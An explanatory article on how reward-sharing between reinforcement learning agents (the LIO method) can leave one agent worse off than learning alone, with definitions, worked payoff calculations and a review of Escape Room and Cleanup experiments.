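# Exploitation in mixed-motive multi-agent learning: when cooperating for incentives leaves an agent worse off than acting alone

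## How do learning agents pay one another to cooperate?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Agents that each pursue their own reward often earn less than they could by cooperating. Around 2020, researchers began to address this by letting agents pay one another. Payments often increase the group's total reward, but not necessarily every member's. An agent can accept payments to cooperate and still earn less than it would have by ignoring them. Paul Chelărescu's Edinburgh master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), calls this exploitation. How it can happen depends on what the agents learn from, which games they play and who bears the cost of a payment.

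### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action; the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks, usually a probability for each available action in each state. The standard aim, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) set it out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. If an episode (one play of the game from start to finish) yields the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

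G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 9.

Policy-gradient methods store the policy as a set of adjustable parameters, typically those of a neural network. After each episode, they adjust the parameters to make actions that were followed by a high return more probable. Actor-critic methods also estimate the return expected from a given state and compare each action's result with that estimate. Both methods use rewards without regard to their source, so if another agent's payment is included in the return, it reinforces the preceding action exactly as a reward from the environment would.

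With several learners, the model becomes a Markov game, in which the next state depends on all the agents' actions and each agent has its own reward function. In a team game all agents share one reward, and in a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss. Payments between agents have a purpose in mixed-motive games, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

Learning is also harder for each agent when several learn at once, because the other agents are part of its environment and keep changing as they learn. Independent learning ignores this. Each agent learns only from its own environmental reward, and no incentives are sent or received. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents don't reason about one another's learning.

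### What makes a game a social dilemma

The simplest social dilemmas have two players and two actions, cooperate and defect, and so four payoffs. Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector gets T (temptation). Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when these conditions hold:

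- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the defector or the cooperator in a lopsided round.
- T > R or P > S, or both.

The last condition supplies the reason to defect. Where T > R, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, which the literature calls greed; where P > S, a player protects itself by defecting against a defector, which it calls fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both. In the version that matters here the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

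| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

So R is −1, P is −2, S is −3 and T is 0. A player who defects gets 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator and −2 instead of −3 against a defector, so defecting is always better by 1. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets −2, when each would have gotten −1 if both had cooperated.

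A table like this treats cooperation as a single act, but outside textbooks it usually takes a series of actions. Leibo and colleagues developed the sequential social dilemma to allow for that. One of their examples is Gathering, a grid game in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. A hit earns no reward and helps the shooter only by leaving more apples to collect. Defection in this game is clearly a policy of constant firing rather than any single action. The researchers therefore sorted trained policies by how often they used the beam, classing peaceful ones as cooperative and aggressive ones as defecting. They then matched the policies against each other and used the long-run returns as R, P, S and T. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if these values satisfy the inequalities above.

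Cooperation then becomes a matter of degree, since policies in the middle of the range count as neither cooperation nor defection. Agents also have to learn how to cooperate, which takes time and can go wrong. The game Gathering had the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but how aggressive the agents became depended on the environment. They learned to fire much more where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for longer.

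### Three games

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested the best-known method of payment between learners on three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma above. In that game, the agents played five rounds per episode, and each agent saw what both had done in the previous round.

They devised the second game, Escape Room, themselves. In its smallest form two agents begin at a start position and can move to a lever or to a door. The door opens only for an agent whose partner pulls the lever. Leaving through it earns +10 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after five steps. Going to the lever costs 1, a wasted move (to the door, say, when nobody is at the lever) also costs 1, and standing still costs nothing. The rules give these results for a single step:

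| What the two agents do | Environmental rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| One pulls the lever, the other takes the door | −1 and +10 | 9 |
| Both stand still | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Both go to the door | −1 and −1 | −2 |
| Both go to the lever | −1 and −1 | −2 |

Unlike mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which leaves both players equally well off, the best joint outcome in Escape Room is unequal because the agent at the door receives the entire gain and the agent at the lever takes a loss. Only a payment can even this out, and it must exceed 1 for the lever-puller to do better than an agent that never moved. Larger versions have N agents, M of whom must pull the lever. With three agents and two at the lever, the highest possible total reward is 8.

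In the game Cleanup, apples grow on one side of a grid and a river on the other side collects waste. An agent earns +1 for each apple it collects. The apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and past a threshold they stop growing. Each episode starts above that threshold with no apples, so none grow until agents clear enough waste. An agent clears waste by firing a cleaning beam, which earns it nothing directly. Yang and colleagues made the conflict sharper than in earlier versions by fixing the agents' orientation, so that an agent had to go to the river to clean and could not do it from among the apples. Their episodes lasted 50 steps, on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares.

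### Incentives and who bears their cost

An incentive is a reward that one agent, the giver, sends to another, the recipient, in order to change what the recipient learns to do. One agent can be both. The recipient's reward at each step becomes

total reward = environmental reward + the sum of what the other agents send

and the recipient learns from the total. This settles what a payment does for the agent that gets it, and leaves open what it does to the agent that sends it.

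*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) compares several ways for agents to give one another reward. Under zero-sum gifting, the giver loses exactly what it gives, so the agents' rewards still add up to the total from the environment. Under a fixed budget, each agent starts the episode with an allowance that it can give away but cannot keep, so giving doesn't reduce its own reward. A replenishable budget works the same way, except that it starts empty and grows with the environmental reward the agent collects. Both kinds of budget create new reward, so a group's total can rise through gifts alone, even if its members collect no more from the environment. Anyone comparing totals across methods therefore has to check which rewards they include.

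The experiment used Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples that regrow only if enough others are left nearby. Agents could tag one another with a beam, which removed the target from play for 25 steps, or fire a gifting beam, which split a reward of 1 among the agents in range. The fixed gifting budget was 40 per episode, and the replenishable one grew by 1 for every two apples picked. Without gifting, the agents overharvested from roughly training episode 1,500 to 3,500, and their returns collapsed. Agents with either kind of budget did the same. Only the agents with zero-sum gifting avoided this collapse. They reached their best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

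Lupu and Precup attribute much of this success to tagging rather than generosity. Early in training the agents act largely at random, so a zero-sum giver keeps losing reward through accidental gifts. It can prevent the loss by tagging whoever stands in front of it. These agents therefore learned to aim early, and their tagging also kept the number of active harvesters down to a level the apples could support. Gifts may also have encouraged restraint. When the experimenters switched off both beams and re-tested agents saved in the middle of training, the zero-sum agents harvested with more restraint than the rest, which the experimenters attribute to earlier gifts. Under all three arrangements, real gifts had all but disappeared by the end of training, since each agent did best by taking the others' gifts and making none.

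Some later work still deducts each gift from the giver's reward. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, for example, selfish agents can give away some of their own reward. The alternative is to raise the recipient's reward without lowering the giver's. *Learning to Incentivize Others* is closer to this alternative than its equations first suggest.

### Learning to Incentivize Others

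Yang and colleagues proposed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) in 2020 to address a problem with adding a "give reward" action to an agent's options, as the gifting experiments did. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode. But a reward given to another agent changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often over many episodes, so the giver may see no benefit within the episode.

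LIO therefore splits each agent in two. One part is an ordinary policy. The other is an incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's own observation and the actions the others have chosen, and puts out a payment for each of them. Payments run from zero to a fixed maximum, 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other two games, which the designers chose so that a payment could outweigh the cost of cooperating. They are never negative, so an agent can reward but cannot fine. Training repeats the following round:

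1. The agents play an episode with their current policies. At each step every agent receives its environmental reward plus whatever the others' incentive functions pay for the action it took.
2. Each agent, as a recipient, updates its policy to increase its total reward, payments included.
3. The agents play a new episode with the updated policies.
4. Each agent, as a giver, adjusts its incentive function to increase the following quantity:

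giver's environmental return in the new episode − α × discounted sum of the payments it made in the first episode

The weight α sets how heavily payments count against the giver. For the adjustment in step 4, the algorithm calculates how a slightly larger payment would have changed the recipient's policy update and how the resulting change in the recipient's behaviour would alter the giver's environmental return, then multiplies the two effects. This requires knowledge of how the recipient learns. The giver already has that knowledge in the basic version, but in a decentralised version it estimates the other agents' policies from their observed actions and simulates their updates.

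The giver's objective does not include the recipient's return, which matters to the giver only because it affects the recipient's behaviour. A payment is worth making if it leads the recipient to act in a way that benefits the giver, and a smaller payment with the same effect would serve the giver's objective at least as well.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to show the mechanism in full. Let η_C be what agent 1 pays agent 2 for cooperating and η_D what it pays for defecting. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, each update changes agent 2's probability of cooperating in proportion to

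η_C − η_D − 1

The 1 in the expression is the amount an agent gains by defecting in the payoff table. With no payments the expression is −1, so cooperation declines however the other agent plays, which is why independent learning fails. Cooperation grows once the payment for cooperation exceeds the payment for defection by more than 1. The giver earns 2 more when its partner cooperates than when its partner defects (−1 rather than −3 if the giver cooperates, 0 rather than −2 if the giver defects), so its updates raise η_C, the payment for cooperation, and lower η_D, the payment for defection. Both agents do this, and according to the analysis they converge to mutual cooperation.

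The proof leaves out the cost of paying, and the weight on that cost, α, was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. In Cleanup it was 0.0001, so a payment of 1 lowered the giver's objective by only 0.0001. In Escape Room it was 1, but the cost part of the update had one tenth the learning rate of the benefit part. Yang and colleagues explain that a large α drives payments to zero before agents have had time to learn from them, while no cost at all may lead to large payments that serve no purpose. They also keep the cost out of the policy's updates because they argue that the policy should not be penalized for payments made by the incentive function. A payment therefore never reduces the reward from which the giver's policy learns, and lowers only the incentive function's objective, often by very little.

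### What LIO achieved

In two-agent Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the optimal collective return of 9 over 20 independent runs, and with three agents they came close to 8. Independent policy-gradient learners finished below zero, either staying at the start or going straight to the door. Learners with an added give-reward action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. Yang and colleagues also found that the LIO agents that ended up at the lever received incentives for pulling it and almost none for anything else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents settled near mutual cooperation, as the analysis predicts.

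The Cleanup result comes from five runs. Two LIO agents collected far more reward than ordinary actor-critic learners and approached the score of a centrally trained pair that maximised their joint reward. One LIO agent cleaned the river, while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary learners also discovered cleaning, but then both went after the apples. To test which behaviour the harvester rewarded, the experimenters periodically paired it with scripted partners, including one that cleaned properly and one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. For much of training, the harvester gave markedly larger rewards for successful cleaning. After 40,000 episodes it was rewarding misses too. The experimenters suggest this was probably because its real partner no longer missed and the learned distinction had weakened.

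These results are strong for their time, but they measure the group's return. In Escape Room, a collective return of 9 means +10 for one agent and −1 for the other before payments. Each agent's return after payments depends on the size of those payments and can't be worked out from the total. The same is true in Cleanup, where a pair can be efficient even though one agent picks hardly any apples.

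LIO remains a standard point of comparison, though it is no longer the strongest method. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, ran it on the same Prisoner's Dilemma and again found high cooperation. Cooperation broke down when they multiplied all the payoffs by a common factor, which leaves the dilemma intact, because the incentives LIO learns are tied to the absolute size of the rewards. In further tests with rewards that changed during training, LIO held up in a four-player coin-collecting game but deteriorated in the other games. Their payoff table for LIO adds the incentives each player receives without subtracting those it sends.

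Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their closing statement on broader impact that agents still maximise their own rewards, so how to stop one from misusing its incentive function to exploit others is an open question. They also note that a LIO recipient cannot reject an incentive. Chelărescu's review *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) takes up this concern with a hypothetical agent in Harvest that has unlimited rewards to give. The agent pays the others to leave most of the map unexplored and keeps the apples there for itself. That example involves deliberate manipulation, but the exploitation in Chelărescu's thesis does not require deception. A recipient can lose by cooperating if its rewards from the environment and its payments from other agents add up to less than it would have earned alone.

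## When does an agent count as exploited?

Chelărescu asks why an agent should cooperate if doing so leaves it worse off than acting selfishly. He measures exploitation as how much less the agent earns than it would have earned by learning on its own. The result depends on which payments are counted, how many episodes the comparison covers and how much the returns vary by chance.

### The definition

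For agent i in episode t, the thesis defines exploitation as

e(i, t) = max(0, G_AC(i, t) − G_SL(i, t))

- G_AC is the baseline. It is the agent's return in episode t of a training run in which all the agents learn independently by an actor-critic method.
- G_SL is the agent's return in episode t of a separate run in which the agents can pay one another. It includes both environmental rewards and payments. SL stands for "social learning", Chelărescu's name for any method in which agents learn from one another's rewards as well as from the environment's.
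- The maximum with 0 turns every negative difference into zero, so an agent that does better with incentives scores 0.

If an agent would earn 0 alone and earns −1 with incentives, its exploitation is 1. If it earns 3 with incentives, its exploitation is 0, the same as if it had earned 0.

The formula is counterfactual. An agent can't both follow the incentives and ignore them in the same run, so the baseline comes from a second run in which no agent offers incentives. How the agent fares in that run may differ from how it would fare if it were the only agent to refuse them.

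Statisticians and philosophers define harm in much the same way. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare a person's actual outcome with the outcome under a default action, such as giving a placebo, and count only the cases in which the default would have been better. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. The harm is therefore 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

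Chelărescu's formula has the same form, with independent learning as the default. It also resembles regret, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes as the difference in expected reward between an agent's policy and a reference policy. Like ordinary regret, the formula doesn't account for who gained from the agent's loss. It detects that an agent fell short of its baseline, but showing that another agent's payments caused the shortfall requires evidence about what the agents did.

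### Two other meanings of the word

In most writing on reinforcement learning, exploitation is the opposite of exploration. An agent exploits when it takes the action that has worked best so far, and explores when it tries something else to find out whether it works better. This sense of the word describes a single agent's choice between actions, not unfair treatment.

Exploitability, a term from game theory, is closer but still a different quantity. It measures how far a set of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For two-player zero-sum games, *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) defines it as the average amount the two players could gain by such a change. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If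 both always show heads, the second player could gain 2 by switching to tails and the first could gain nothing, so exploitability is 1. If each shows heads or tails with equal probability, exploitability is 0.

The two measures can give very different results in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) extends exploitability to any number of players by adding up what each could gain by deviating alone. When both players cooperate, each gets −1 and could get 0 by defecting, so total exploitability is 2. But each would get −2 if both defected, so with mutual defection as the baseline, exploitation in Chelărescu's sense is zero. His measure covers what an agent has actually lost relative to learning alone, whereas exploitability covers what a player could still gain or an opponent could take.

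### What counts as a fair payment

Chelărescu calls an incentive fair if it at least equals the recipient's opportunity cost, which is the reward it gives up by not following a competitive policy that rejects all incentives. In Cleanup, cleaning the river carries no direct penalty, but independent learners in his experiment each earned about 5 per episode. An agent that spends the whole episode cleaning and picks no apples gives up that reward, so a fair incentive would be at least about 5.

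The definition sets a minimum and no maximum. The maximum comes from applying the same test to the giver, which should not end up below its own baseline either. Let E_r be the recipient's environmental return when it cooperates and B_r its baseline, and let E_g and B_g be the same quantities for the giver. If the giver pays x in total, neither agent falls below its baseline when

- E_r + x ≥ B_r, so x must be at least B_r − E_r
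- E_g − x ≥ B_g, so x can be at most E_g − B_g

Subtracting the minimum from the maximum gives the surplus, (E_g + E_r) − (B_g + B_r), which is the amount that cooperation adds to the two agents' summed returns. Some payment can keep both agents at or above their baselines unless the surplus is negative, and a larger surplus leaves more room for error in setting that payment.

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the giver defects and gives the recipient a reward of x for cooperating. The recipient gets −3 + x and the giver gets −x. Each would get −2 if both defected, so x must lie between 1 and 2 for neither to be worse off. In two-agent Escape Room with a reward of D at the door, the agent at the lever gets −1 + x and the agent at the door gets D − x. If both would otherwise stand still and earn 0, x must lie between 1 and D.

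| Game | Recipient's return | Giver's return | Baseline for each | Payments that leave neither worse off | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, giver defects | −3 + x | −x | −2 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Escape Room, D = 10 | −1 + x | 10 − x | 0 | 1 to 10 | 9 |
| Escape Room, D = 1.1 | −1 + x | 1.1 − x | 0 | 1 to 1.1 | 0.1 |

The last row is the version Chelărescu used to measure exploitation. He lowered the door reward to 1.1 because independent learners then stay at the start and earn 0. With the original reward of 10, they go to the door and earn −1 each, the same as an agent that pulls the lever without receiving any incentive. Against that baseline, the agent at the lever would not count as exploited.

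Lowering the door reward also makes a fair incentive much harder to hit. LIO's incentive function can give anything from 0 to 2 in a single step. With a door reward of 10, any incentive from 1 to 2 leaves both agents at or above zero, which is half the range. With a door reward of 1.1, only incentives from 1 to 1.1 do so, a twentieth of the range. An incentive just below 1 exploits the recipient, and one just above 1.1 leaves the giver worse off than if it had never moved.

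The outcome in the first row, where one agent defects and pays the other to cooperate, also occurred in an experiment by Yang and colleagues. They paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner that could receive payments but not send them. The ordinary learner came to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, and their collective reward was near −3. That total is the same for every value of x, since a payment only moves reward from one agent to the other, so we can't tell from it whether the cooperating agent got at least the 1 per round that would make its payment fair.

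"Fair" is a weak requirement here. With a door reward of 10, a payment of 1 is fair even though it leaves the lever-puller with 0 and the other agent with 9. That is a poor deal for the lever-puller, but it isn't worse off than alone. An equal split would take a payment of 5.5, which gives each agent 4.5. Similarly, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts people as harmed only if their outcome falls below a default level, not merely because another outcome would have been better for them.

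A fair payment may also be too small to bring about cooperation. If both agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets −1 without any payment, which is better than under mutual defection, so the minimum fair payment is zero. But each could gain 1 by defecting, so an agent learns to cooperate only if cooperating brings it more than 1 in additional payment.

Conversely, a transfer large enough to secure cooperation may be a bad bargain for the player who makes it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) looks for the smallest transfers that remove a dilemma. In the game of Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, a player who committed to the smallest such transfer would keep a reward of only 3, and the paper concludes that committing would not be rational. So a payment must be large enough to change the recipient's behaviour, and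 it must also leave both sides at or above their baselines.

### Counting what an agent pays

In words, Chelărescu describes the return with incentives as environmental rewards plus the incentives an agent receives. That is a complete account for an agent that only receives. An agent that also pays others has an expense, and the sum has to include it:

return with incentives = environmental return + payments received − payments sent

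Suppose two LIO agents cooperate in a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent 1 pays 3 and receives 1.5, and neither pays anything for defection. Both payments are within LIO's limits, and both are large enough to encourage cooperation. The results are as follows:

| | Environment | Received | Sent | Without payments sent | Full return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
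| **Agent 2** | −1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the calculation leaves out the payments sent, both agents appear to do far better than the −2 they would get from mutual defection, so agent 1 would not count as exploited. Their returns would then add up to 2.5, although the environment gave them −2 between them. When the payments sent are included, the returns add up to −2, and agent 1 is 0.5 worse off than its baseline.

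This mistake is easy to make with LIO because the reward its policy learns from doesn't subtract the incentives an agent gives to others. A researcher who calculates an agent's return from that reward would miss what the agent gave away.

Chelărescu's Cleanup result suggests that he subtracted payments from agents' returns, even though his verbal definition doesn't mention them. One agent finished with a return of −60, when it would have earned about 5 alone. This version of Cleanup has no negative rewards, so the environment alone can't produce a negative return. The formula puts this agent's exploitation at about 65, but the figure could not exceed about 5 if payments were not subtracted.

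The agent that lost 65 was the giver, and he describes this loss as exploitation too. But his introduction presents exploitation as something a giver does to a recipient, by leading it into a policy that benefits only the giver. The harvester in Cleanup lost because it gave away too much reward, not because another agent's rewards led it astray. The formula counts both kinds of loss as exploitation. This is useful for many purposes, because an agent deciding whether to take part needs to know about either kind. But a report on exploitation should state whether the losing agent gave away too much or received too little, since a remedy for one loss may do nothing about the other.

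The subtraction applies only if the giver loses what it sends, which it does not under the budgets in Lupu and Precup's gifting experiments. Chelărescu limits his thesis to payments that come out of the giver's return.

### One episode or the whole of training

The formula scores each episode separately, and summing these scores is not the same as comparing total returns. For example, an agent might pull the lever in 1,000 episodes of Escape Room, with a baseline of 0. In each of the first 600, it receives a payment of 2, so its return is 1. The payments then stop, and its return is −1 in each of the remaining 400.

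By the per-episode formula, the agent's exploitation is 0 in each of the first 600 episodes and 1 in each of the last 400, for a total of 400. However, its total return is 600 − 400 = 200, compared with a baseline total of 0, so comparing totals gives an exploitation of 0. If nothing changes, the agent's gain will fall to 0 by episode 1,200, and after that comparing totals will also show exploitation.

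The difference arises because the per-episode formula discards gains before summing. Richens and colleagues also define a benefit, which is the amount by which the actual outcome exceeds the default one. They prove that the expected difference between an action and the default is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. In the example, the benefit is 600, the harm is 400 and the net result is 200. Together, these three numbers describe the agent's situation much better than the 400 alone.

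Chelărescu's wording supports both ways of counting. He writes that an agent's work is being exploited "anytime" its return falls below the independent one, which suggests a judgment for each episode. But he also says an exploited agent could have rejected the rewards and eventually learned a policy with a higher return, which suggests a longer view. The per-episode score better predicts how a trained agent will do if its policy stays the same. In the example, the agent will lose 1 in every future episode, whatever it was paid before. The total is more informative if rewards during training matter in themselves, for instance because the agent manages someone's money while it learns.

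A single bad episode is weak evidence of exploitation. An agent may receive less reward than its baseline because it is still learning a role that will bring more reward later. Early baseline episodes are also unreliable, because the independent learners have not yet learned what works. Comparing episode 50 of one run with episode 50 of another may show only which method learns faster. To judge whether an arrangement has become exploitative, it is better to compare average rewards over a block of late episodes, after both methods have settled, and to report the total over training separately.

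### How noise can look like exploitation

Returns vary from episode to episode, partly because agents explore by acting at random. The formula keeps the differences in which the agent did worse and sets the others to zero, so chance gains no longer cancel out chance losses.

Suppose incentives make no difference on average, and the baseline return minus the return with incentives follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Half the differences are positive, and the average size of those is about 0.8s. The other half count as zero. The average exploitation score is therefore

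s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4s

even though the agent loses nothing on average. Running more episodes doesn't help, because the average settles ever more firmly at 0.4s instead of at zero. The same calculation for other true averages gives these results:

| True average difference | Average exploitation score |
|---|---|
| Agent is better off with incentives by s | 0.08s |
| Better off by 0.5s | 0.20s |
| No difference | 0.40s |
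| Worse off by 0.5s | 0.70s |
| Worse off by s | 1.08s |

An agent that gains from incentives can have a clearly positive score. The error matters little when an agent's losses are large compared with the noise, but it can exceed small losses. The exact figures assume a normal distribution, which is only an approximation in a game with few possible rewards, but the bias occurs without that assumption. For example, if the difference is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, the average score is 0.5 even though the average difference is 0.

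Averaging the differences before cutting off at zero reduces the bias. With n independent pairs of runs, the average difference has a standard deviation of s/√n, so the bias falls to about 0.4s/√n. That is about 0.09s for 20 pairs, the number of runs Yang and colleagues used for each method in Escape Room, and about 0.18s for five, the number they used in Cleanup.

But averaging can also hide real exploitation. The two agents in Escape Room start out alike, and either may end up at the lever. Suppose the door reward is 10 and the lever-puller always receives 0.5, so it earns −0.5 and its partner earns 9.5. If agent 1 is at the lever in half the runs, its average return is 4.5, well above the baseline of 0, even though one agent was exploited in every run. Returns therefore have to be averaged by role rather than by agent number. To study incentives, Yang and colleagues classed each agent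 by whether its final policy was more likely to go to the lever or to the door, and the same method would work for exploitation.

Richens and colleagues can safely cut at zero for each individual case because their method compares the same patient under two treatments, with everything else held fixed. Two training runs can't be matched this way. Even if they start from the same random numbers, the first payment changes what an agent learns, and after that the agents in the two runs face different situations.

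Averaging also can't remove a consistent difference between the methods. In the two-agent Escape Room experiments by Yang and colleagues, LIO agents continued to choose at random at least 10% of the time, and independent learners at least 5%. Two out of three random choices are moves, which usually carry a penalty of 1. An agent that has learned to stand still therefore loses about 0.33 per five-step episode at the 10% rate and 0.17 at the 5% rate. The gap of roughly 0.17 is unrelated to incentives, yet it is larger than the entire surplus of 0.1 when the door reward is 1.1.

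The learning rule may also differ. Chelărescu kept the default settings of LIO's standard implementation, which uses plain policy gradient in Escape Room, but his independent agents were actor-critic learners. A cleaner comparison would train the same agents with and without payments, keeping the learning rule and the amount of exploration the same.

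## What do the experiments show?

Chelărescu trained two LIO agents in Escape Room and in Cleanup and compared their returns with those of independent actor-critic learners. In each game, one agent earned less than its baseline. In Escape Room it was the agent that did the work that carried a penalty, and in Cleanup it was the agent that gave incentives for the work. He kept LIO's default settings, except that he changed the door reward in Escape Room and, in one version, let agents refuse incentives.

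### An unpaid worker in Escape Room

With the original door reward of 10, two independent learners went straight to the closed door and settled at a return of −1. With the reward cut to 1.1, both stood still and settled at a return of 0 over 100,000 time steps of training.

A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose an agent goes to the door, and its partner pulls the lever with probability p. If the partner does something else, the trip costs 1. The average reward for the trip is then

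- 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 when the door reward is 10
- 1.1p − (1 − p) = 2.1p − 1 when the door reward is 1.1

In the original game, which has the larger reward, going to the door is worthwhile on average if the partner pulls the lever more than about 9% of the time. In the modified game, which has the smaller reward, the threshold is about 48%. Untrained agents choose among the lever, start and door roughly at random, so partners initially pull the lever about a third of the time. At that rate, an agent that goes to the door gains 2.67 on average in the original game and loses 0.30 in the modified one. Agents in the original game therefore learn early to go to the door, and they keep going there after their partners have stopped visiting the lever.

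An unpaid lever-puller's loss does not show up against a baseline of −1. That baseline is also unreliable, since Yang and colleagues found that independent learners in the original game sometimes stayed at the start. Measured against those learners, the same unpaid lever-puller would have an exploitation score of 1. Lowering the door reward to 1.1 removes the ambiguity because independent agents then reliably learn to stand still.

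When two LIO agents played the modified game, one took the door reward and the other pulled the lever. The lever-puller kept pulling after its partner had stopped giving it incentives, and its return settled below 0. Under the game's rules, an agent that pulls the lever without incentives gets −1 and its partner gets 1.1. Cooperation therefore raises the pair's total from 0 to 0.1 but leaves the lever-puller worse off by 1.

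The modified game leaves little room for a better result, since only a payment between 1 and 1.1 keeps both agents at or above 0. Exploration alone could use up this surplus of 0.1. At LIO's minimum rate of 10% random choices, each agent fails to make its intended move about once in 15 tries. If the agent due at the lever stands still, for example, its partner loses 1 by going to a closed door. Such slips would reduce the pair's combined reward by about 0.12 per episode, so even two agents that had found a perfectly fair payment would have trouble beating a pair that never moved. The result shows that LIO can leave a worker unpaid in a game with almost nothing to share. The original LIO experiments offer some evidence on whether it also does so in a game with more to share.

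### Payments when the door reward is 10

In the Escape Room experiments by Yang and colleagues, the agents at the lever still received incentives late in training. This appears to contradict the thesis, where the incentives stopped.

But a payment in this game is fair only if it is at least 1, not merely above zero. The published result is also an average over all the lever-pullers. If half of them received 1.2 and the other half nothing, the average would be 0.6, and each unpaid agent would lose 1 per episode. The paper's appendix describes a single run in which something like this may have happened. Yang and colleagues remark that the agent at the door does not always need to pay, because LIO models how the recipient learns, and payment may be unnecessary in episodes where the recipient is already inclined to pull the lever.

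The same appendix contains better evidence of a loss at the original reward. In an asymmetric version of Escape Room, only the first agent can use the door and only the second can pull the lever. The first agent earns 10 for leaving and takes a penalty at every step until the second pulls the lever. The second agent takes a penalty for moving and can never earn a positive reward from the environment. When both were ordinary policy-gradient learners, the second agent stood still and earned 0. When a LIO agent took the first role and could give its partner incentives, the second agent learned to pull the lever, and the combined return came close to the maximum of 9. But the second agent's average reward, including incentives, was between −1 and 0. Yang and colleagues explain that the incentives need not stay above 1 once early training has made the recipient more likely to cooperate.

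They don't describe this as exploitation, but it fits Chelărescu's definition. The comparison is cleaner than his in one respect, because the second agent learns by the same method with and without payments, so a change of learning rule can't explain its loss. A shortage of reward can't explain it either, because the first agent earned 10 and could have paid up to 2 per step. The size of the loss is less certain. If the average was only just below 0, exploration could explain the loss.

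The smaller door reward is the most obvious of several possible reasons why payments stopped in the thesis but continued, at least on average, in the original symmetric game. If the lever-puller quits, its partner loses the chance of 10 in the original game but only 1.1 in the modified one, so it has much less to gain from paying. LIO's training method may soften this effect. It adjusts the incentive function with Adam, an optimiser that scales each update to the typical size of recent ones, and uses a separate optimiser for the cost of paying. Cutting the door reward by almost 90% therefore need not weaken the push towards paying by the same proportion.

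LIO's settings may also have suited one game better than the other. Yang and colleagues tuned the exploration and learning rates for their own experiments, and Chelărescu kept the defaults after changing the reward. The rescaling test by Altmann and colleagues showed that LIO is sensitive to the size of rewards, but lowering only the door reward also changes how the gains from cooperation compare with the losses. The difference could also be chance, if the thesis showed the kind of run that an average over 20 runs would hide. Training LIO at several door rewards between 1.1 and 10, with many runs at each, would help separate these explanations.

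Escape Room doesn't force payments to fade. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a central designer learns which incentives to give the players. In the two-agent game, it learned to pay the agent that ended up at the lever just over 1 in most episodes, which barely covers that agent's cost and is almost exactly the smallest fair payment. The agent at the door eventually received nothing. The designer was not a player with a door reward of its own to protect, so a peer might not pay as reliably.

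### A ruinous payment in Cleanup

For Cleanup, Chelărescu gives these approximate returns, from which the differences and totals follow:

| | Independent learning | LIO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleaner** | 5 | 100 | +95 |
| **Harvester, which pays the cleaner** | 5 | −60 | −65 |
| **Both together** | 10 | 40 | +30 |

LIO raised the collective return by 30, to four times that of the independent learners. But the cleaner's return rose by 95, while its partner's fell by 65.

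The figures also allow an estimate of the payment. Payments cancel out in the total, so the pair must have collected about 40 apples. If the harvester picked nearly all of them, as the harvesters did in the original LIO experiments, it earned about 40 and paid about 100. The most it could pay was 2 per step over the default 50 steps, or 100 in total, so it was apparently paying close to the maximum throughout.

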